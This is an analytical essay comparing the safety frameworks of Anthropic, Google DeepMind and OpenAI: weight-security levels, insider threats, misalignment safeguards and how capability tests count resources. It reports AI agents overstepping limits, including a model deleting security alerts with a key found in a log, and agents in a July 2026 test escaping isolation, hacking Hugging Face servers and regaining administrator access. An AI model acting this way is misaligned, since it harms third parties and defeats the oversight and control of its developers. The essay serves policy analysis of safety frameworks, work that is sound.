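| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
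| AI research, acceleration | 3 | The speed-up depends on a company's workflows as well as the model |
| AI research, automation | 4 | None given, since the danger justifies substantial costs |

Google DeepMind added level 2+ to RAND's scale. It adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to level 2, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from getting access alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and harden the data centres.

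The reasoning in the weapons row has a gap: the people who steal a model may not be the people who use it. A skilled group might steal the weights for money or prestige and post them online, where a less skilled group could download them. Level 2+ partly allows for this because it covers hackers with more resources than the attackers in the threshold. It doesn't cover a state agency that steals a model and then loses control of it. Whoever found that copy would still need enough computing power to run it, which would rule out some of the poorest attackers.

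In AI research, the actors who would gain most from stealing a model are also the best able to steal it. A company or government with many chips could use the model to build a much more powerful one. This is why the levels in the last two rows are higher, although Google DeepMind emphasises that level 4 would have to apply across the whole field.

All these levels are recommendations based on the assumed thief. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it judges that adequate, for example because it matches the security other companies give similar models.

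### Which insiders count?

In version 2.2, Anthropic said its ASL-3 security should keep out groups including activists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make the excluded groups meaningfully more dangerous.

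Anthropic also widened the exclusion for insiders. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covers any employee who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would be outside the standard.

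Anthropic reasoned that its lower weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also judged that the relatively few employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

This is plausible as a claim about likelihood. If 200 employees had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of a theft would be about 2% a year, and the chance that someone would find a jailbreak might well be higher. But theft can contribute as much to the total risk, or more, even if it is rarer, because Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

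Anthropic's current policy suggests stronger security for more capable models. For its novel weapons threshold, where the assumed attacker is a well-resourced team, it recommends protection roughly in line with RAND level 4. This is far above the 2+ that Google DeepMind recommends for weapons, and much of the difference comes from the attackers each company assumes. Anthropic recommends a similar level for automated research, where the threats include users backed by top-tier states. For that threshold, it also recommends protection against insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. The policy therefore covers employees whom version 2.2 left out when the model would be more valuable to a thief.

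However, these are recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

Staffing may be one reason for the gap, since Anthropic estimated in 2025 that ASL-3 security alone would require 5 to 10% of its employees. The recommended security level could also fall without any change in the model, because Anthropic would base it on the strongest plausible actors outside a credible safety regime. Developers who joined such a regime would no longer have to guard against theft by one another.

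### What each OpenAI threshold triggers

OpenAI does not assign a RAND level to any threshold. All three of its High thresholds require the same security controls, such as strict access limits, several layers of defence and outside audits. Stein-Perlman would like OpenAI to follow Anthropic's example and state which attackers it expects to withstand. That would be useful because the likely thieves differ with the model's capabilities. A terrorist group might want a model that helps with biology, while a rival developer would be more interested in one that speeds up AI research.

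The other safeguards do vary by threshold.

| Threshold | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Yes | Before external release | None listed |
| Cybersecurity, High | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement, High | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| Any Critical threshold | Further development stops until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | Same | Same |

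The first row follows from the assumed actor, because a novice outside the company needs access to the model to get its help. The cyber row has an extra requirement because a model with these skills might get past OpenAI's own monitoring. For self-improvement, OpenAI describes High as a milestone at which acceleration may be beginning. By then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work it would need at Critical.

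Stein-Perlman objects that only cyber capabilities clearly trigger OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. He tentatively wishes that internal use of a model with High self-improvement capability also triggered them. The resource assumptions support his view, since OpenAI would probably use such a model widely and let it work on the code used to produce its successors.

The other two companies have required more at this point. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company, at its lower AI research threshold, to make a case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind requires protections for high-risk internal use at both of its AI research levels.

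OpenAI's best reply is that such a model should reach the cyber threshold first, because a model good enough at programming to assist every researcher is probably also good at hacking. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, as High for cybersecurity but ruled out High for self-improvement. If later models reach the thresholds in the same order, the safeguards against misalignment will already apply when a model reaches the self-improvement threshold.

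This reply works better for escape than for sabotage. An AI research assistant with permission to change training code can corrupt that code without hacking anything. OpenAI's system card includes results from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In Apollo's tests of whether a model can sabotage other models, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the best of ten attempts, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and outperformed human experts. So a model can be good at sabotaging research while still below the High threshold for research. Apollo explicitly told the model to sabotage and did not test whether it could hide the sabotage, so the result shows technical ability in a simple setting.

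OpenAI's recent practice is a stronger answer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that monitoring is now mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations whenever either involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools and had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

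OpenAI thus decides whether to monitor a model internally based on how capable the model is and what access it has, rather than on the category of its most dangerous skill. In practice, this addresses much of Stein-Perlman's concern. But the published framework still has the old table, and a company can drop a practice more easily than a published commitment.

### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

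The cyber row has already caused a public dispute. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and violations could cost them millions of dollars.

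OpenAI replied that these safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

The text partly supports both sides. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's description of the risk, but the list of required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous. However, Stein-Perlman, a critical reader, had noted in his review of the new framework that it was unclear whether the safeguards depended on long-range autonomy.

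OpenAI's reading makes a safeguard depend on a second ability, autonomy, that OpenAI cannot measure directly. If the proxy tests give the model too little time or too few tools, they may miss it, and the safeguard then won't apply. A cautious developer would assume the ability was present until it had a good test for it, much as OpenAI may assume an upper bound when a model sandbags.

An incident in July made OpenAI's position harder to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to their test. The models reportedly worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

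### When the test is the dangerous use

The Hugging Face incident exposed another gap. At the High capability level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and a cybersecurity test may not count as such a deployment. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

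Yet a good misuse test creates many of the conditions for an accident. Testers turn off refusals, choose the most powerful settings and supply hacking tools, because an attacker might manage to do the same. Tests of GPT-5.3-Codex had already shown a milder sign of this risk. In one cyber range, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task.

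After the July incident, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff should pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%. OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

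Isolation makes a test safer but can make it less realistic, because a real attacker can use the internet. Testers have to supply a substitute, such as saved copies of useful web pages, or allow for the difference when they interpret the result. OpenAI designed one of the cyber ranges for a model that could look up a flaw made public in 2025, but ran GPT-5.3-Codex on it without web browsing. The model found the flaw anyway by probing the system. A slightly weaker model might have failed because it couldn't read a web page available to any attacker.

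## When does the line between a user's resources and an AI's own break down?

A tester decides at the start what resources a model gets, such as a budget, a set of tools or saved copies of web pages. Outside a test, an agent can acquire more as it works, which makes it harder to tell whether a resource came from the user, the developer or the AI system. This happens when an agent spends a user's money, when a model builds something more dangerous than itself, and when a model uses one dangerous skill to get the resources for another.

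### Spending the user's money

The weather watcher with the discontinued station is a small example of the problem. Suppose again that her display is dead, so she gets a working program from the model only 5% of the time, and that she has the $1,500 for a specialist with a 95% success rate. She has a 20% chance of finding a specialist by herself, so her chance of getting a working program without the model is 19%. If she gives the money to an agent that finds a specialist 80% of the time, her chance rises to 76%. The model therefore crosses her 50-point threshold, with an uplift of 57 percentage points, without writing any code.

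A test of the model's programming would have missed this. The money was hers, but the agent did the searching and hiring. A workable rule is to count whatever the user hands over at the start as the user's, and whatever the agent adds as the model's ability. If an agent turns $1,000 into $5,000, the user supplied $1,000 and the other $4,000 reflects what the model can do. The rule fits the uplift formula because the user would have had the $1,000 without the model.

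None of the three companies states such a rule, but OpenAI says its biology tests also measure how well a model works with tools, "such as ordering precursor materials via the Internet". So OpenAI counts purchasing as part of the model's ability, at least in these tests.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology requires that a model work "without human intervention", a condition that is harder to apply. If a model pays a technician to carry samples between machines, the condition literally isn't met, because a person has intervened, even though nobody has helped the model decide anything. Under the rule above, the technician's work counts as something the model bought, so the condition is met. This second reading suits a safety document better, because the danger is the same whoever carries the samples.

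Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist. An agent that hired such a specialist under a false pretext would not have replaced anyone, yet the team using it would still have the expertise. Deceiving an expert for months is arguably a different danger from knowing what the expert knows, but none of Anthropic's other thresholds clearly covers that deception.

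Some safeguards also weaken when an agent spends money. While the agent runs on the developer's computers, closing the user's account stops it but doesn't cancel a server it has already rented or dismiss the people it has hired.

### Building something more capable

A model can lack an ability and still build something that has it. For example, a general model that is poor at recognising birdsong might be able to train a small specialised model that is excellent at it. This is a problem for Google DeepMind's rule that a model poses an acceptable risk if it is below all of the company's capability levels.

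For its most advanced research level, Google DeepMind warns that an actor "(or AI systems)" with enough computing power could use a model that automates AI research to reach capabilities "much more powerful than those in the other CCLs" (Critical Capability Levels). The level therefore also serves as an indirect threshold for weapons and cyber attacks. The warning applies whether a person or an AI system controls the computing power.

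Models below this level are the harder case, because a competent engineer may need only a few weeks to train one specialised model, far less than the work of a whole research team. Anthropic's old threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher was closer to the engineer's work.

An invented example shows how a model could pass every separate test and still be dangerous. Let a score of 60 on a birdsong test stand in for a dangerous level of ability. A specialised model scores 50 after 1,000 hours of training on one chip, and every tenfold increase in effective hours adds 10 points:

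score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(E ÷ 1,000),

where E is the number of chip hours multiplied by the efficiency of the training method.

The developer runs three tests on a general model, which falls below the threshold in each. In the ability test, the model gets 1,000 hours and trains a specialist that scores 50; the threshold is 60. In the research test, it makes training four times as efficient; the threshold is five times. In the resource test, it starts with a fixed sum and finds offers cheap enough to buy 3,000 hours; the threshold is 5,000.

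| What the general model may do | Chip hours | Efficiency | Effective hours | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with the test budget | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Improve the training method | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 56 |
| Buy more computing power | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 55 |
| Do both | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 | 61 |

The two skills multiply each other, and no separate test measures their product.

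Google DeepMind partly addresses this question by trying to test both the model alone and, with added software and computing power, the systems that people will probably build with it. These systems clearly include an agent built around the model, but it is less clear whether they include a second model that the agent trains.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing this question in a footnote about models it derives from other models, for instance by fine-tuning or distillation (training a model on another's outputs). If the original model was below High, the new one ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. This rule is sensible for a smaller copy, which will usually be weaker than the original, but it works poorly for a specialized model trained on new data. The footnote also covers only models OpenAI makes, not those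 a customer's agent might train.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) argues formally that separate tests cannot rule out such cases. It proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, one of which requires the other two. If each agent has one of the two required capabilities, they can reach the third only together. The counterexample is deliberately minimal and does not show how often separate tests fail in practice.

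*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) provides older experimental evidence on a slightly different problem. In its experiments, an adversary split malicious tasks into parts and gave them to different models. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced code with security flaws in 43% of attempts, while neither exceeded 3% alone.

This result probably reflects refusals more than ability. The stronger model was more likely to refuse and the weaker one was less capable, so the adversary gave each model the parts of the task it would complete. Developers usually test models against thresholds with refusals removed, and the stronger model might have done the whole task in such a test. The experiment is good evidence against approving safeguards one model at a time, but weaker evidence that a combination can have an ability that neither model has, as in the birdsong example.

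### Using one capability to pay for another

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication counts only harm that a model causes "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. This exclusion sensibly avoids counting the same harm twice. If a model shuts down a power station and also copies itself, OpenAI can assess the attack under cybersecurity alone.

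The distinction between a user's resources and an AI's own works less well when hacking is only a way to get resources. OpenAI would assess a model that obtains its own computing power under different parts of its framework, depending on how the model obtains it.

| How the model gets computing power | Where OpenAI would assess it |
|---|---|
| Honest earnings | Replication, if the model also commits crimes that together cause severe harm |
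| Fraud without hacking | Replication, if the crimes together cause severe harm |
| Hacking, with skill at High or Critical | Cybersecurity |
| Hacking, with skill below High | Unclear |

The last row depends on what counts as a tracked capability. If any hacking counts, the model falls outside the replication category and below the cyber thresholds, so OpenAI's framework requires no safeguards for it. If only hacking at High or above counts, the model stays in the replication category, which has no thresholds but commits OpenAI to further research. This case is plausible because a model might not need High-level skill to take over poorly protected computers.

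The exclusion also makes replication look less dangerous. In the earlier example of petty fraud by two million copies, renting computers used up most of the proceeds. A model that hacked into computers instead would avoid nearly all of that cost, so hacking may be what makes replication affordable on a large scale. OpenAI's definition excludes hacking before the company assesses whether replication can cause severe harm, which makes it harder for replication to meet the criteria for a Tracked Category.

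OpenAI's warning about High-level hacking together with long-range autonomy combines two categories, but it concerns only models that get past OpenAI's own controls. It would cover a model that took over OpenAI's computers, whereas taking over somebody else's would count as an ordinary cyber attack. In either case, the threshold doesn't address what the model might do with the computers afterwards, such as run its own AI research.

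The long-range autonomy category could cover a model that hacks to get computers and then uses them for AI research, but OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards only for models already at High or Critical in some Tracked Category. A model slightly below High in both hacking and AI research would not trigger the report, even if it could carry out both steps.

OpenAI has some room to deal with such cases because its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence together when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's safeguards reports could also consider a chain of several skills, but OpenAI writes them only for models that have crossed a threshold. If each skill in a chain is just below High, recognizing the combined risk depends on the group's judgment alone.

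### What the agents took in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far beyond the resources their developer had given them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had asked them to complete ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible.

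Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can.

| Resource | What OpenAI provided | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
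| Computers | An isolated environment for each run | The ability to run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and control of an OpenAI research cluster |
| Network | An internal service for software packages, but no direct internet access | Access to the public internet |
| Credentials | A shared login for the package service | Exposed logins of Hugging Face users, then credentials from inside Hugging Face's systems |
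| Information | The test tasks | Limited private data and four private code repositories |
| Help | None from agents on other tasks | A message board on which agents shared discoveries and divided up work |

The agents reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting weaknesses in the package service. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Within 13 hours they went from running code in one part of those systems to controlling machines in several clusters. They also used an outside account as storage and another company's customer application as a base for their attacks. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

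According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right answer to their task but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. It did not, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

In OpenAI's framework, the closest description of the incident is hacking combined with long-range autonomy, but none of the usual headings fits well. It was not misuse in the ordinary sense, because no malicious user was involved. Nor was it quite replication, since the agents took over computers to find answers rather than to keep themselves running.

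It also shows how a test's resource limits can fail. The agents pooled work and computing power from evaluations that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and together they could do far more than any one of them could alone. If 50 agents can share their hours, a limit of 100 hours per agent allows 5,000 hours of work on a single task.

Resources also passed from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a stored key and some code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Judging that model by the resources OpenAI had given it would have overestimated its skill, because the earlier agents had already done part of the work.

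The incident is strong evidence of what agents can do under weak restrictions, but its unusual conditions make it much weaker evidence of how often they would do it in everyday use. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. When OpenAI later tested models with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some agents also identified the activity as wrong and declined to join in.

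OpenAI concluded that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into attacks that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. It was writing about computer security, but capability tests have the same problem when evaluators design each one as if the model won't use its other skills.

### Stating a budget

The simplest remedy is to state the starting resources in each threshold. Anthropic already does this in places, with its example of a team with millions of dollars and its limit of five times the cost of human researchers. OpenAI similarly suggests that safeguard tests measure testers' "success per resources" as they try to get past a model's refusals. It could describe a model's capabilities the same way, for instance by specifying which tools and access it means when it judges Astra Critical "with the right tools and access."

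A cyber threshold might give the user $50,000, one month and a set of permitted tools. Whatever the agent bought, earned or built in that month would count as part of the model's ability. This would settle cases like the weather watcher's, because nobody would have to decide who owned a resource halfway through.

One drawback of using a fixed sum of money is that what it buys changes. If the price of computing power halves, $50,000 buys twice as many hours, which in the birdsong example would raise a specialist's score from 58 to 61 and take an unchanged model over the threshold. That is the right result, since real attackers would pay the lower price too, but the developer has to test old models again.

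A developer could also choose a small budget to keep its models below the threshold. Nobody knows exactly what attackers can spend, so the choice would be hard to prove wrong, but publishing the figure would at least let outsiders challenge it. As the pooled computing power in July showed, a budget also limits a test only if the tester can enforce it.

### Testing combinations

Testing every combination of capabilities would take too long. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which would take more than three years to test one after another at a week each. A developer could instead choose a few plausible routes to harm and test each from beginning to end, giving an agent a goal, a starting budget and all the tools it might need.

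Such a test covers many skills at once, but a failure is hard to interpret because the agent might get stuck on a payment form and never reach the step where it would have been dangerous. The test is also riskier to run because it has to be realistic enough to let the agent obtain new resources. The July incident arose from a test of a single skill in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

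OpenAI has begun to run one kind of combined test, in which it says teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The test can show whether the company's controls hold against several models working together, though it doesn't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Lowering the separate thresholds would take less effort. In the birdsong example, a specialist becomes dangerous at 10,000 effective hours. With thresholds of a twofold efficiency gain and 5,000 chip hours, no model below both could reach that figure. But the developer would also have to restrict a model that made training four times as efficient and could buy only 1,500 hours, although its specialist would score 58. Covering more skills this way will lead the developer to restrict more harmless models.

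### Counting what a model could build

A developer could also judge a model by the best tool or specialised model it could produce. This most directly addresses harm done through what a model builds, but it only makes sense with a limit on time and computing power. Without one, a competent coding model might build almost anything and so cross every threshold at once.

It also needs a baseline. If a user could use public software to train a specialist model that scores 55, a general model that helps her train one that scores 61 has added 6 points. Without this comparison, the developer would attribute to its model everything that ordinary software already makes possible.

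The most awkward problem is that testers may have to produce a dangerous specialised model to find out whether an AI can build one. This is fine for a birdsong model, but a dangerous model would itself need guarding. Testers could instead use harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but they would then have to argue that success on those tasks carries over to dangerous ones.

### Why keep separate thresholds?

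Separate thresholds are easier to use. Biologists can judge a biology test without waiting for a hacking test, and each result shows which safeguards are needed. A combined score could hide a serious danger, because a model that was excellent at biology and poor at everything else might score as average. OpenAI split up its old "Model autonomy" category partly because replication and self-improvement require different tests.

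These are good reasons to keep the thresholds and add links between them. A developer could require a single end-to-end test, with a stated starting budget, whenever a model is above one threshold or close to two. The general model in the birdsong example had reached 80% of the research threshold and 60% of the resource threshold. If the developer had counted anything over half as close, that model would have needed the combined test, while most weaker models would have avoided the expense of testing.

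OpenAI could turn its exclusion clause into a link of this kind. It would assess a theft of computing power under cybersecurity, then assess under replication how many copies of itself the model could run on the stolen machines and what those copies could do. It would only have to assign each loss to one category to avoid counting damage twice.

OpenAI's planned revision is a chance to make this change, since OpenAI wants the new framework to reflect the environments models operate in as well as their capabilities. In practice, OpenAI already judges its protections against a model's capabilities and access at each stage of development. A reviewer who looks at what a model can access doesn't need to decide whether the user, the developer or the model supplied it. But OpenAI makes this judgment internally, and outsiders can't predict the result as they could from a published threshold with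 a stated budget.
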